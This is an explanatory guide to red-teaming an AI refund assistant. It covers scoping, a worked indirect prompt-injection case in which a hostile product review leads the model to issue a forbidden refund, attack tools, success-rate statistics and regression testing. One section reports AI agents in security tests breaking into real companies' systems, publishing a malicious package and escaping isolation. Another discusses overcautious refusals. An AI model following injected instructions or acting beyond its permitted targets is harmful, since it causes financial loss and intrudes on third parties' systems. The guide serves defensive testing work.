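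Step 7 turns each risk into one or more attack scenarios, which specify the environment, the access point and the combination of techniques. The institute divides an attack on the model into three parts, illustrated here with a hostile review.

| What the team tests | Example |
|---|---|
| Can the malicious input reach the model? | The review gets past the moderators, and the search retrieves it for an ordinary question |
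| Does the model produce harmful output? | The model calls the refund tool for an order that doesn't qualify |
| Does the output get past later checks and cause harm? | The simulated payment system pays |

Testing the parts separately is useful even when the whole attack fails. If the review gets through the first two parts and only the payment system stops it, the retailer knows it depends on one control.

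The team then ranks the attack scenarios by the time and money available and checks them for legal, ethical and social problems. If the team decides not to run a high-risk scenario, the institute still wants that scenario in the report.

Some red teams use a simpler format with five fields: the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. The hostile review would look like this:

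- System: the assistant, including its index and refund tool.
- Actor: a dishonest customer.
- Technique: indirect prompt injection.
- Weakness: nothing screens retrieved reviews for instructions, and the model may follow them.
- Impact: the retailer pays a refund it doesn't owe.

The five fields do not include the environment or the access point, so they are more useful for comparing findings than as a plan for testers. If several attacks have different impacts but exploit the same weakness, one fix may stop all of them. The actor can also be an honest customer who gets a harmful answer by accident, so the format suits safety problems as well as security ones.

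### Roles, stop rules and urgent findings

In the institute's process, the system's managers or the security department propose the exercise, and senior management decides whether to run it. An attack planner then leads the testing, with help from data scientists and people who know the business. The manager responsible for the system supplies information and a test environment. Someone who understands each connected system should also take part, which for the retailer means someone from payments.

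The manager knows the system and needs a say in the scope, but could use that influence to leave out the riskiest part. The attack planner's independence should prevent this, though that independence is hard to guarantee if the two share a boss. Recording who removed an item from the scope and why would be one safeguard.

A company without enough skilled staff can hire outside testers. The institute suggests that the contract cover confidential information, required security measures, a ban on subcontracting, audits where necessary, and liability for problems during the exercise. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor. Good signs include reproducible tests over several messages, custom attacks that find something new, and human checks of serious findings. Warning signs include selling stock jailbreaks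 as original work, claiming complete coverage, and testing only what the model writes and not its tool calls, an approach that could easily miss a fraudulent refund.

Before testing starts, the team tells everyone who runs an affected system what will happen and when. It may also ask for changes to alarms that the exercise would set off. A real attacker could take advantage of this because their activity could look like part of the test. The institute therefore wants teams to prepare for a real attack during the exercise. The retailer could give its testers a fixed list of accounts and treat suspicious activity from any other account as a real attack.

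The team also agrees on stop/go criteria, the conditions for halting or continuing the exercise, and on whom to contact when something breaks. The institute says to use the company's existing procedure for security incidents if it has one.

The institute requires critical weaknesses to be reported immediately, which takes some preparation. If a tester discovers in staging that the refund tool never checks who owns an order, the live assistant probably has the same flaw. The tester needs to know beforehand whom to call, and that person needs the authority to switch off the tool.

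### The planning phase of OWASP's manual

The web page for OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, lists eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP published the manual without calling it a draft, so the comment period that was open in July appears to have ended.

According to NeuralTrust's account of the July draft, teams use the planning phase, which the page names but doesn't describe, to define objectives, assemble the right mix of skills and set rules of engagement (the limits on what testers may do). During reconnaissance, the next phase, testers gather information about the target. For example, they might infer its model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. In the mapping phase, testers then identify every point where an attacker could reach or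 influence the system.

This order differs from the Japan AI Safety Institute's, which has the team study the system before setting the scope. Under the manual's order, testers may discover an entry point that nobody knew about when they agreed on the rules, and they would then have to ask for a change to the scope before attacking it. The retailer already knows which model it uses and where its documents come from, so it can save time by telling its testers at the start.

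### Why agents need isolated test environments

An agent under test can act outside the test if its environment allows it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Irregular, an outside partner, ran the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that neither company had known about. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with Irregular.

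In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real and not part of the exercise.

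Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. They occurred in six runs, about one in 23,500, so a short trial of the test environment would probably have shown nothing wrong. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the earliest incident happened in April and that Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the activity, so testers can't rely on victims to report a breach.

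Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had wrong information about their surroundings. This explains much of what happened, but in the most serious case, Claude continued after recognising that the target was probably real. In two of the four runs, it wrongly concluded that the real company was a deliberate part of the exercise. Either a correct statement about internet access or a list of permitted targets might have prevented that mistake. According to Help Net Security, the instructions did not limit where Claude could look.

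The review followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's test environment was meant to be isolated, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which checking the configuration wouldn't have revealed. Teams therefore also need to watch for unexpected traffic leaving the environment.

The refund assistant is much less likely to do something like this, because its instructions are to help customers and its only tool issues refunds. But the retailer might use an AI agent to attack the assistant, and that agent's instructions would be much closer to those in Anthropic's tests. A simpler danger comes from copying the live configuration, which the test copy should match. A developer who copies everything will also copy the password for the real payment system, and the next successful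 attack would then pay out real money.

For the retailer, these precautions follow from the incidents:

- Replace live passwords and the addresses of outside services with test versions.
- Block all outgoing connections except those on a short list.
- Try to reach an outside address from within the environment before the first attack and after every configuration change.
- Give any attacking agent a list of permitted targets, and don't use the names of real companies for fictional ones.
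- Have a person check the logs while the exercise is running, and name the person responsible for isolation.

The last of these is especially important when two companies share the work, since each may assume the other has checked. Anthropic said it would check its outside partners' infrastructure more rigorously and improve its monitoring of test transcripts.

### A one-page scope for the refund assistant

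This is how the retailer could write the scope for the review feed. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What the retailer and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer use a product review to obtain a refund that the rules forbid, or to see another customer's order? |
| Version | The frozen release candidate with the review feed connected |
| In scope | Review form, moderation, index, search, system prompt, input filter, fine-tuned model, refund tool |
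| Out of scope | The payment provider's systems, the website's servers, poisoned training data, insulting or biased answers, the clerks who approve large refunds |
| Attacker | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account and several weeks to spare |
| Access points | The review form and the chat box |
| Testers' knowledge | Black-box for two days, then six days with the system prompt, search settings and logs |
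| Environment | An isolated staging copy with made-up customers and simulated payments |
| Level of proof | Confirmed success |
| Success criterion | The simulated payment system records a refund that breaks a written rule, or an answer contains another test customer's order details |
| Minimum coverage | 50 hostile reviews across 20 products, including products that customers rarely ask about |
| Budget | 20 person-days over three weeks: 5 for preparation, 8 for attacks, 5 for analysis and reporting, 2 for retesting; no more than 10,000 messages |
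| Stop rule | Stop at once if test traffic reaches an outside system, real customer data appears or the live service slows down. Any tester can stop the exercise, but only the head of payments can restart it |
| Urgent findings | Phone the head of payments within an hour if an attack would probably work on the live assistant |

The success criterion uses payment records because the assistant might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. How often testers should repeat an attack and how they should count partial successes are questions of measurement.

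The attacks take up 40% of the budget, close to the share in Ofcom's estimate for a much larger exercise. If the testers run out of time before trying all 50 reviews, they have to report that. OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage in advance and treating gaps in it as findings.

Some of the exclusions are debatable. A hostile review could make the assistant insult customers, and a retailer more worried about its reputation might include such attacks in the scope. Excluding the website's servers is reasonable only if somebody tests them separately.

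Leaving out the clerks is riskier, because they may approve a bad refund that the assistant recommends. The simulated shop has no clerks, so the testers should report this risk as untested. The retailer still needs the trials with real staff.

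## How are the attacks run and their success measured?

The retailer's testers have eight days and up to 10,000 messages to attack the review feed. They can write the messages themselves, have a tool send them in bulk, or give an AI agent a goal and let it plan the attack.

### People, tools and agents as attackers

A human tester can use knowledge of the business. For example, they might notice that the assistant becomes more generous after apologising for a late parcel, and build the next message on that. But people are slow and make mistakes when judging results. Ofcom warns that inexperienced reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful output.

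An automated tool sends many prepared or generated messages and checks the answers. It can try one attack in hundreds of wordings and encodings, and repeat each version often enough to find a flaw that appears once in 200 attempts. Help Net Security's *PyRIT* describes Microsoft's tool of that name as a way to automate routine tasks, not a substitute for manual red teaming.

An AI agent running an attack reads each reply and decides what to do next. Promptfoo (2025), a company that makes red teaming software, describes an agent that remembers what it learns during a test. In one example, the agent had obtained a patient's ID and planned to use it to query a prescription system. An agent attacking the retailer could use an order number in the same way. This is the vendor's own account and doesn't show that agents find more vulnerabilities than people do.

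| Attacker | Tends to find | Tends to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Attacks that exploit the shop's own rules | Flaws that appear only once in hundreds of attempts | Skilled hours |
| Automated tool | Known attacks in many wordings, and how often each works | Attacks that depend on details nobody gave it | Setting up, model use, reviewing results |
| AI agent | Attacks with several steps that reuse earlier discoveries | Flaws whose value it doesn't recognise | Many model calls per attack, isolation, supervision |

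These are general tendencies, not measurements.

All three kinds of attacker can send single messages or hold long conversations. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the two separately, because an assistant that refuses a request in the first message may agree to it by the tenth.

### How PyRIT, garak and promptfoo are built

PyRIT, garak and promptfoo are open-source tools with the same four basic parts. A generator produces the attacks, a target receives them, a grader decides whether each one succeeded, and a log records the results. The tools name these parts differently, and garak's names are especially confusing because its "generator" is the connection to the target.

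| Part | PyRIT | garak | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A model, an application or a storage location | A model or a web interface (the "generator") | A model, a web interface or a browser session |
| Attack generator | Stored prompts, "converters" that reword or encode them, and "attacks" that run the whole sequence | "Probes", each for a particular weakness | "Plugins" that write attacks for one weakness, and "strategies" that deliver them |
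| Grader | A scoring engine that gives a yes or no, a category or a point on a scale | "Detectors", mostly fixed rules | Configurable detectors and a language model |
| Log | A database of conversations, scores and results | A record of every attempt, and a separate list of successes | A report on each weakness, with its severity and suggested fixes |
| Maintainer | Microsoft | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI |

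PyRIT's storage targets are useful for testing the review feed. Microsoft says one target can be a storage location that a later target reads from, so a tester could plant a hostile review and then ask the assistant about the product. Microsoft also provides a graphical interface for attacking by hand while keeping the same records.

garak is more of a ready-made scanner. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it runs every probe by default and collects ten outputs for each prompt. This is a quick way to check the fine-tuned model for known jailbreaks. To test refunds, the retailer would have to add a detector that reads the simulated payment system.

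promptfoo can refine an attack over several rounds. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes software on the tester's side that requests attacks from a cloud service, sends them to the target, and asks for better ones if they fail. It stops when it finds a weakness or reaches a limit on attempts. The retailer should check what this service learns about its assistant before using it.

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, with its code still under the open-source MIT licence. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to the free tool and offers large customers a separate managed service. A retailer that uses promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's would have reason to repeat the comparison with another tool because OpenAI owns promptfoo, although ownership isn't evidence of bias.

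### What attack success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that meet a success criterion fixed in advance. If testers ask 200 questions about a product with a hostile review and the simulated payment system records 4 forbidden refunds, the rate is 2%.

The testers also need a rule for partial successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts them as successes when it reduces human judgements to yes or no. That makes sense for harmful text, because part of a dangerous answer can still be dangerous. The retailer's criterion requires a recorded refund, so a blocked refund doesn't count as a success. The testers should still record how far each attack got.

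Suppose, using invented numbers, that the search retrieved the review in 120 of the 200 attempts, the model called the refund tool in 10, and the payment system paid in 4. The success rate is still 2% of all attempts, but the payment system stopped only 6 of the 10 bad calls. If the retailer loosened its payment checks, the rate could rise to 5% even if the model didn't change.

The attacks also have to ask for something forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Counting an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack makes a model look less safe than it is. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted refunds that its own rules allow as successful attacks.

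### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers run each test several times and report a rate rather than a single pass or fail. Developers control the amount of variation with a setting called temperature.

A red team has two rates to report: success per attempt, which is the chance that a single attempt works, and success within k attempts, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If attempts are independent and each has chance p of working, the second rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

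Mixing up the two can make a large difference. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper whose jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a competing method. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and keeping the most promising, while the 31% came from generating only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

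Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. In the earlier study, 31% had worked on a single try. When they tried each request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% worked at least once. Repeated tries alone can therefore produce results that look like those of a sophisticated attack.

When testers use several attacks, the same average success rate per attempt can go with very different success rates within k attempts. If each of 100 attacks works 1% of the time, the average is 1%, and about 63 of them will work at least once in 100 tries each. If one attack always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one will work, however many times the testers try. The retailer could block that attack quickly, whereas the first case points to a general weakness. Testers should report a rate for each attack as well as the average.

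#### No successes in 100 attempts

If a tester tries one attack 100 times in separate conversations and never gets a refund, the attack's true success rate may still be above zero.

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

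The bound assumes the attempts are independent. One hundred messages in one conversation are not independent, because an early refusal can influence later answers. The bound also applies only to the attack the tester tried.

The retailer's scope requires 50 hostile reviews. Testing each one 100 times with a single question would use 5,000 of the 10,000 messages. If every attack failed, the upper bound on the average success rate across all the reviews would be about 0.06%. But a thief needs only one review that works, so the bound for each review also matters, and that would still be about 3%.

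#### A 1% success rate over 100 attempts

If the attack works 1% of the time, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A thief who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one refund, and a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of never seeing the attack succeed.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. If the retailer locks an account after five suspicious requests, the thief's chance of success on that account falls to about 5%. The retailer would also have to make new accounts difficult to open, since 20 accounts with five attempts each would bring the chance back to 63%.

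### When the grader is wrong

These calculations assume the grader is right. A false positive is a failed attack that the grader marks as a success, and a false negative is a successful attack that it misses.

In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security consultancy NVISO used promptfoo to attack a deliberately weak chatbot that relied on its model to decide who could use which tools. The model grader passed the chatbot on 93.33% of the tests. A manual review found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which reduced the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit a set of 15 tests, with failures rising from one to two.

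In larger sets, false positives can cause as much trouble. The next table shows 1,000 attempts, of which 40 really succeeded. The grader misses 25% of the successes and wrongly flags 2.5% of the failures as successes; both rates are invented.

| | Grader reports success | Grader reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Attack failed | 24 (false positives) | 936 | 960 |
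| **Total** | **54** | **946** | **1,000** |

The grader reports a success rate of 5.4%, but the true rate is 4%. Nearly half of the reported successes are failed attacks that the grader misclassified, because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones. Even if every attack had failed, the reported rate would have been about 2.5%.

If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can estimate the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship:

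reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Here, the reported rate is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.025 × 0.96 = 0.054. Solving for the true rate gives (0.054 − 0.025) ÷ (0.75 − 0.025) = 0.04. This works only if the error rates are correct for this assistant and these attacks. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a grader is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true rate of 50%, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The same problem can distort a comparison between two versions of one assistant.

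#### How well model graders agree with people

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a model grader with human labels on 600 examples. The grader missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified. Its miss rate was highest in biology (33%) and lowest in cybersecurity (11.4%). Its false positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% in the other areas.

The human labels were good but not flawless. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the examples, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and the score corrects for agreement by chance. The examples concerned dangerous knowledge, so the error rates may not apply to refunds, but they show how many successes a model grader can miss.

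Grading by fixed rules can be worse. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared garak's default graders, which are mostly rules such as keyword searches, with a language model grading the same responses to the same attacks. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. A keyword search can mark a refusal as a successful attack if the refusal repeats a forbidden word.

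Erez and colleagues report that their approach raised grader accuracy from 72% to 89%. They measured accuracy by comparing the graders with a second language model, which they checked against human labels. This is weaker evidence of improvement than a direct comparison with people would be, though the disagreement between graders doesn't depend on the second model being right.

A model used as a grader may refuse to process harmful material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a model without the usual restrictions to reduce this problem.

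#### Checking refunds and other outcomes

For refunds, the retailer can avoid most of these difficulties by checking the payment record. OWASP AI Exchange says that checking for an attack's downstream effects usually works better than scanning the model's text. The retailer also needs the refund rules and the order details to separate forbidden refunds from legitimate ones.

Leaked order details are harder to detect, because a search for another test customer's order number would catch an exact copy but could miss a description of what that customer bought. A model grader could check for such descriptions, and a person could review every attack it marks as successful. The person should also read a random sample of the attacks it marks as failed. If a sample of 300 contains no leaks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks marked as failed that did leak details is about 1%.

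### Adaptive attackers and clean results

A fixed set of attacks usually understates what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because a real attacker reads the assistant's refusal and tries something else. Developers may also have adjusted the prompt and filter to block the attacks in the set, so a good score can mean only that the assistant resists those attacks.

In NVISO's experiment, too, the share of tests that the chatbot passed appears to have fallen, from 86.66% to 73.3%, when promptfoo revised its attacks in response to the chatbot's answers. With 15 tests, that would mean four successful attacks instead of two. The difference could easily be due to chance, and NVISO cautions that adaptive attacks don't always do better.

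The retailer should therefore give its testers time to adapt their attacks, since automatic rewording isn't a full substitute. OWASP AI Exchange says that resistance to reworded attacks mainly stops people who are just playing around, and that high-stakes systems must withstand deliberate attackers.

If the testers adapt their attacks, use a good grader and still get no refund, that is evidence that the tested version resists those attacks. The number of attempts puts an upper bound on each attack's success rate. The result doesn't cover untried attacks, a changed version or an attacker with more time.

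An assistant that refuses every refund would also pass the attack tests. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing ordinary requests alongside the attacks. The retailer could include 200 legitimate refund requests and check that the assistant handles them properly.

### Rating severity and recording findings

Attack success rate shows how often an attack works, but not how much harm it does. To decide whether a test has failed, OWASP AI Exchange weighs the severity of the harm against how likely someone is to present the attack. It assumes that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood is high if they can type directly to the assistant. For a hostile review, the likelihood depends on whether attackers can get the review into the index unnoticed.

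For systems that take actions, OWASP AI Exchange bases severity on four things:

- how much the system can do without a person;
- whether the effect persists into later sessions;
- whether it can spread to other agents;
- whether anyone can undo the damage.

For systems with a retrieval index, the assessment also covers whether the attack crosses an access boundary and whether it affects a single document or a shared source. An alert can reduce the risk if staff can respond before the money is sent.

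The next table applies these ideas to three invented findings.

| Finding | Success per attempt | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review leads to a refund that the rules forbid | 1% | High | No clerk checks it, a thief can keep trying, and the money may be hard to recover |
| The assistant reveals another customer's order | 0.5% | High | The information crosses between customers, and nobody can take it back |
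| The assistant reveals part of its system prompt | 60% | Low, unless it helps with another attack | The leak causes no direct loss |

The most frequent finding is the least severe. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom see them.

A finding needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and check the rating. OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps and the observed rate. Promptfoo's reports include the type of weakness, its severity, the route of the attack and ways to fix it. For the refund assistant, a full record would contain:

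- the version and settings that the testers attacked;
- the complete conversation, any planted documents, and any inside information that the attack needed;
- the number of successes and attempts, and the rule for when to stop;
- the grader, its verdict, and whether a person confirmed it;
- evidence of the effect, such as the simulated payment record;
- the severity and the reasons for it;
- a suggested fix.

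If promptfoo stops at its first success on the eighth try, the testers shouldn't report a success rate of one in eight. Rates calculated this way are too high on average because the run always ends on a success. To measure the rate, the testers should repeat the successful attack a fixed number of times.

Keeping every attempt also lets the retailer correct mistakes. If it discovers that its grader missed a type of leak, it can regrade the saved answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such corrections are often impossible when researchers haven't kept detailed logs. The saved attacks can also be used to test later releases.

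### Is red teaming just for show?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that red teaming is ill-defined and can be done for show. For example, a retailer could leave its assistant's refund tool out of scope, spend an afternoon sending old jailbreaks, and truthfully announce that the assistant had passed a red teaming exercise. Customers would learn almost nothing from the announcement about whether their orders were safe.

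Ofcom's findings from the same year support the complaint about definitions. Every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming, but there was no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it required or what should happen afterwards. Evaluators also had no industry standard for what makes a good exercise. Ofcom found the results hard to compare because each exercise uses different attacks.

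Some harms are difficult to define even within one exercise. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues' term "dissentive risks" for complex or contested outcomes, such as stereotyping. Two careful graders with different views could disagree about whether an answer is a stereotype. A forbidden refund is much easier to define, so this part of the criticism applies less to the retailer than to a company testing a general chatbot for bias.

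Ofcom considers the flexibility of red teaming an advantage, because testers can adapt to a particular product and change course during the exercise. A standard set of prompts would make two firms easier to compare but would remove that flexibility.

Red teaming doesn't always have to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often use it to prove that a problem exists. If a tester gets a retailer's application to issue one forbidden refund and can show the payment record, the retailer has something to fix, however anyone defines red teaming. The paper's criticism applies to teams that compare success rates without defining what they measured.

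These replies are good reasons to keep doing red teaming, but they don't address the complaint that it is done for show, because a company can follow a detailed guide and still choose an easy scope. Ofcom also notes that some researchers and civil society groups can't assess models independently, which makes companies' claims harder to check.

If the retailer wants others to rely on its red-teaming exercise, it should publish what the testers could attack, what they left out, what counted as success and how many attempts they made. It should also say what it changed as a result. It can withhold the text of the attacks until the fixes are in place.

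## How does a finding become a test that is run on every release?

Suppose the testers report that a hostile product review makes the assistant pay a forbidden refund in about 1% of attempts. The retailer could repair the fault and move on, but a later change might bring it back. To notice that, the team has to turn the attack into a test. (The figures for the retailer in this section are invented.)

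### From one finding to a lasting test

A developer first has to reproduce the attack in staging, using the same version, planted review and question. At a 1% success rate, this may take about 300 attempts, so 50 failed attempts don't mean the testers were wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that when outputs vary, developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance result or a problem in the environment. Developers have to control, replay or at least log the random parts of a run. Setting the temperature to zero isn't enough. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a method for specifying and testing AI agents, explains that rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause variation.

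The log contains the exact call that the model made to the refund tool, so the developer can send that call to the simulated payment system without running the model. If the system pays the refund, there are two faults: the model sometimes follows instructions in a review, and the payment system never checks whether the order qualifies for a refund. Testing for the second fault takes only one attempt because it doesn't involve the model.

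The developer then looks for the shortest version of the attack that still works, removing one sentence or message at a time. Counting calls to the refund tool can be faster than waiting for a refund after every cut. For example, if the model calls the tool in 5% of attempts, but the payment system rejects most of these calls because they exceed the refund limit, counting calls reduces the work from 300 attempts per cut to about 60. The developer should also keep the original attack, since a filter may treat the short version differently.

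Next, the red team writes variants, say twelve, with other products, languages and false claims. It gives eight to the developer and keeps four for the retest. Software can help with ordinary cases. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts the rules from a prompt and generates tests for them. Across 22 prompts and four models, its tests led the models to produce more invalid outputs than tests from another generator based on a language model. The retailer could use the tool to generate a test for every refund rule, but people would still need to think of the attacks.

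Developers have to set the pass criterion before making the repair. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that an exact comparison with an expected answer won't work, because many different answers can be acceptable. For this case, the retailer could require no forbidden refunds and at most 4 forbidden tool calls in 200 attempts. A model that still made such calls in 5% of attempts would pass about 3% of the time, while one that made them in 1% would pass about 95% of the time. If the grader can't reach a verdict on a safety rule, Song counts that as a failure.

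Each case also needs an owner, or nobody will correct it when the refund rules change. Song has a business owner approve the intended behaviour and an engineer maintain the tests. Here, these two people could be the head of payments and a named developer.

The developer then makes the payment system check eligibility and adds a screen for instructions in reviews. The retest covers the original attack, the short version, all twelve variants and some harmless requests. If it passes, the case goes into the suite with a record like this:

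| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Set-up | A hostile review of a test product, and an order 40 days old under a 30-day return rule |
| Request | An ordinary question about the product |
| Payment test | Send the saved refund call once; the system must refuse it |
| Model test | 200 attempts, with no forbidden refunds and at most 4 forbidden calls |
| Harmless twin | An honest review that mentions a refund |
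| Owners | The head of payments for the rule, a named developer for the test |
| Review the case when | The return rule changes or the retailer disconnects the review feed |

According to NeuralTrust, the July draft of OWASP's manual also pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it in use. The retailer could set an alert for refund calls that follow a retrieved review, which would help if an attacker found a thirteenth variant.

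### Three sets of tests

Running every case 200 times after every prompt edit would take too long, so the team divides the suite, adapting Song's design to the retailer.

| Set | When it runs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Small | On every change | Payment tests, the most severe attacks, cases for the rule that changed and a few ordinary requests |
| Scheduled | Every night | All open cases, with more attempts, long conversations and generated variants |
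| Held-out | Before release | Cases that the developers haven't seen, run on both the old and new versions |

Song puts 5–15% of all cases in the small set, including every safety case and every fault the team has fixed. In a suite made mostly of attacks, those alone would exceed 15%, so the retailer would have to choose among them by severity. Song also moves each fixed case permanently into the set used before release. The team can use such a case to check whether an old fault has returned, but not whether the repair stops an attack the developers haven't seen. They can test that with the four variants the red team kept back, until someone uses those variants to debug a failure.

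Song warns against saving money by testing with a weaker model, because models differ in how well they follow instructions. A better way to save is to replace outside services with simulated ones that choose each reply based on the request. If they replay recorded replies in a fixed sequence instead, the test will fail when the assistant looks up the customer before the purchase rather than after it, even though the sequence of look-ups doesn't matter.

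The cost of a test depends largely on the number of trials. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. At $5 to $15 per trial, each check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price the same check would cost about $150. A short chat about a refund probably costs closer to three cents than to $5.

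Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results based on too few trials. In his evaluation of the tool, which he developed, he reports that stopping each test once the evidence was clear reduced the number of trials by 78%.

### How well regression suites work in practice

In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tested a release gate on two frozen sets of 60 tickets, one from customer support and one from IT. Removing key safety rules from the prompt cut the share of answers that complied with policy from 97% to zero on the support tickets and from 93% to zero on the IT tickets. The gate blocked the release in both cases. However, the share of support tickets sent to the right department rose from 28% to 35%, so a team tracking only routing accuracy would have thought the new prompt was better.

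The planted fault was extremely obvious. A subtler change, which biased how the model routed tickets, also failed the gate on both datasets, but on the IT tickets policy compliance fell by only two points. That is about one ticket in 60 and could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a gate can catch a disastrous prompt edit, but weak evidence that it can catch small regressions.

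*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed one marketing assistant through 38 test runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. Failures became new tests, and the suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Each additional test took about six seconds, and the full suite took about 13 minutes.

The gate rejected only the first two runs, both because too few answers cited their sources. The safety score never fell below its 95% threshold, so removing it from the gate wouldn't have changed any decision. A 95% threshold would be too loose for refunds, because a suite of 100 attacks could pass even if five of them reliably obtained a refund.

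Many projects appear to have no such tests. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely covered adversarial inputs or failures across several tool calls. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) traced drops in quality across versions of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent. The project's public tests checked that the software functioned, but not how well the agent did its work, so they couldn't have caught the drops before release. The study suggests that the project likely left out tests of the agent's work because of their cost. Both studies looked at public repositories, and companies may also run private tests.

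### Harmless requests

The new screen for instructions in reviews could easily block honest reviews. "They refunded me in two days" contains the same words as many attacks, and if the screen removes such reviews, customers lose useful answers. The attack tests would still pass, just as they would if the assistant refused every refund, so the suite also needs tests with harmless requests.

Song calls this failure "avoidable abstention", meaning that the agent refuses or hands over a request that it had the evidence and authority to handle. He sets a limit on how often this may happen, and exceeding it blocks a release, just as a security failure does. According to NeuralTrust, the metrics in OWASP's draft include the false-positive rate, here the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block.

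The most useful harmless test cases closely resemble the attacks. For each attack, the retailer could write a request with the same subject and vocabulary that the rules allow, such as a refund on day 29 of a 30-day return period. Easy questions about opening hours would not reveal an overcautious filter.

Comparing releases on groups of similar cases also helps, because a single case is too noisy to judge by and an overall score can hide a group that has become much worse. Suppose the old release handled 194 of 200 harmless requests correctly and the new one handles 188. A difference that small could be chance, but if all six new failures involve reviews that mention refunds, the screen is the likely cause. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argued early on that LLMs need a different kind of regression testing. *CASPER* (2026) takes up its suggestion of testing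 by "slices", meaning groups of related cases.

### How a suite loses its value

#### Developers tune to the cases

When a test fails, the quickest fix is often to add the test's wording to the filter or a sentence about it to the prompt. After a year of such fixes, the assistant may pass every open case and still fail against a new version of an old attack, even if nobody cheated.

Held-out cases are the main defence against tuning the assistant to the open tests. If it blocks 98% of open attacks but only 80% of similar held-out ones, the developers have probably tuned it to the open set. They will want to read the held-out cases that failed, and sometimes they need to. Under Song's rule, once someone inspects a held-out case to debug a change, it moves to the open suite and a new case replaces it.

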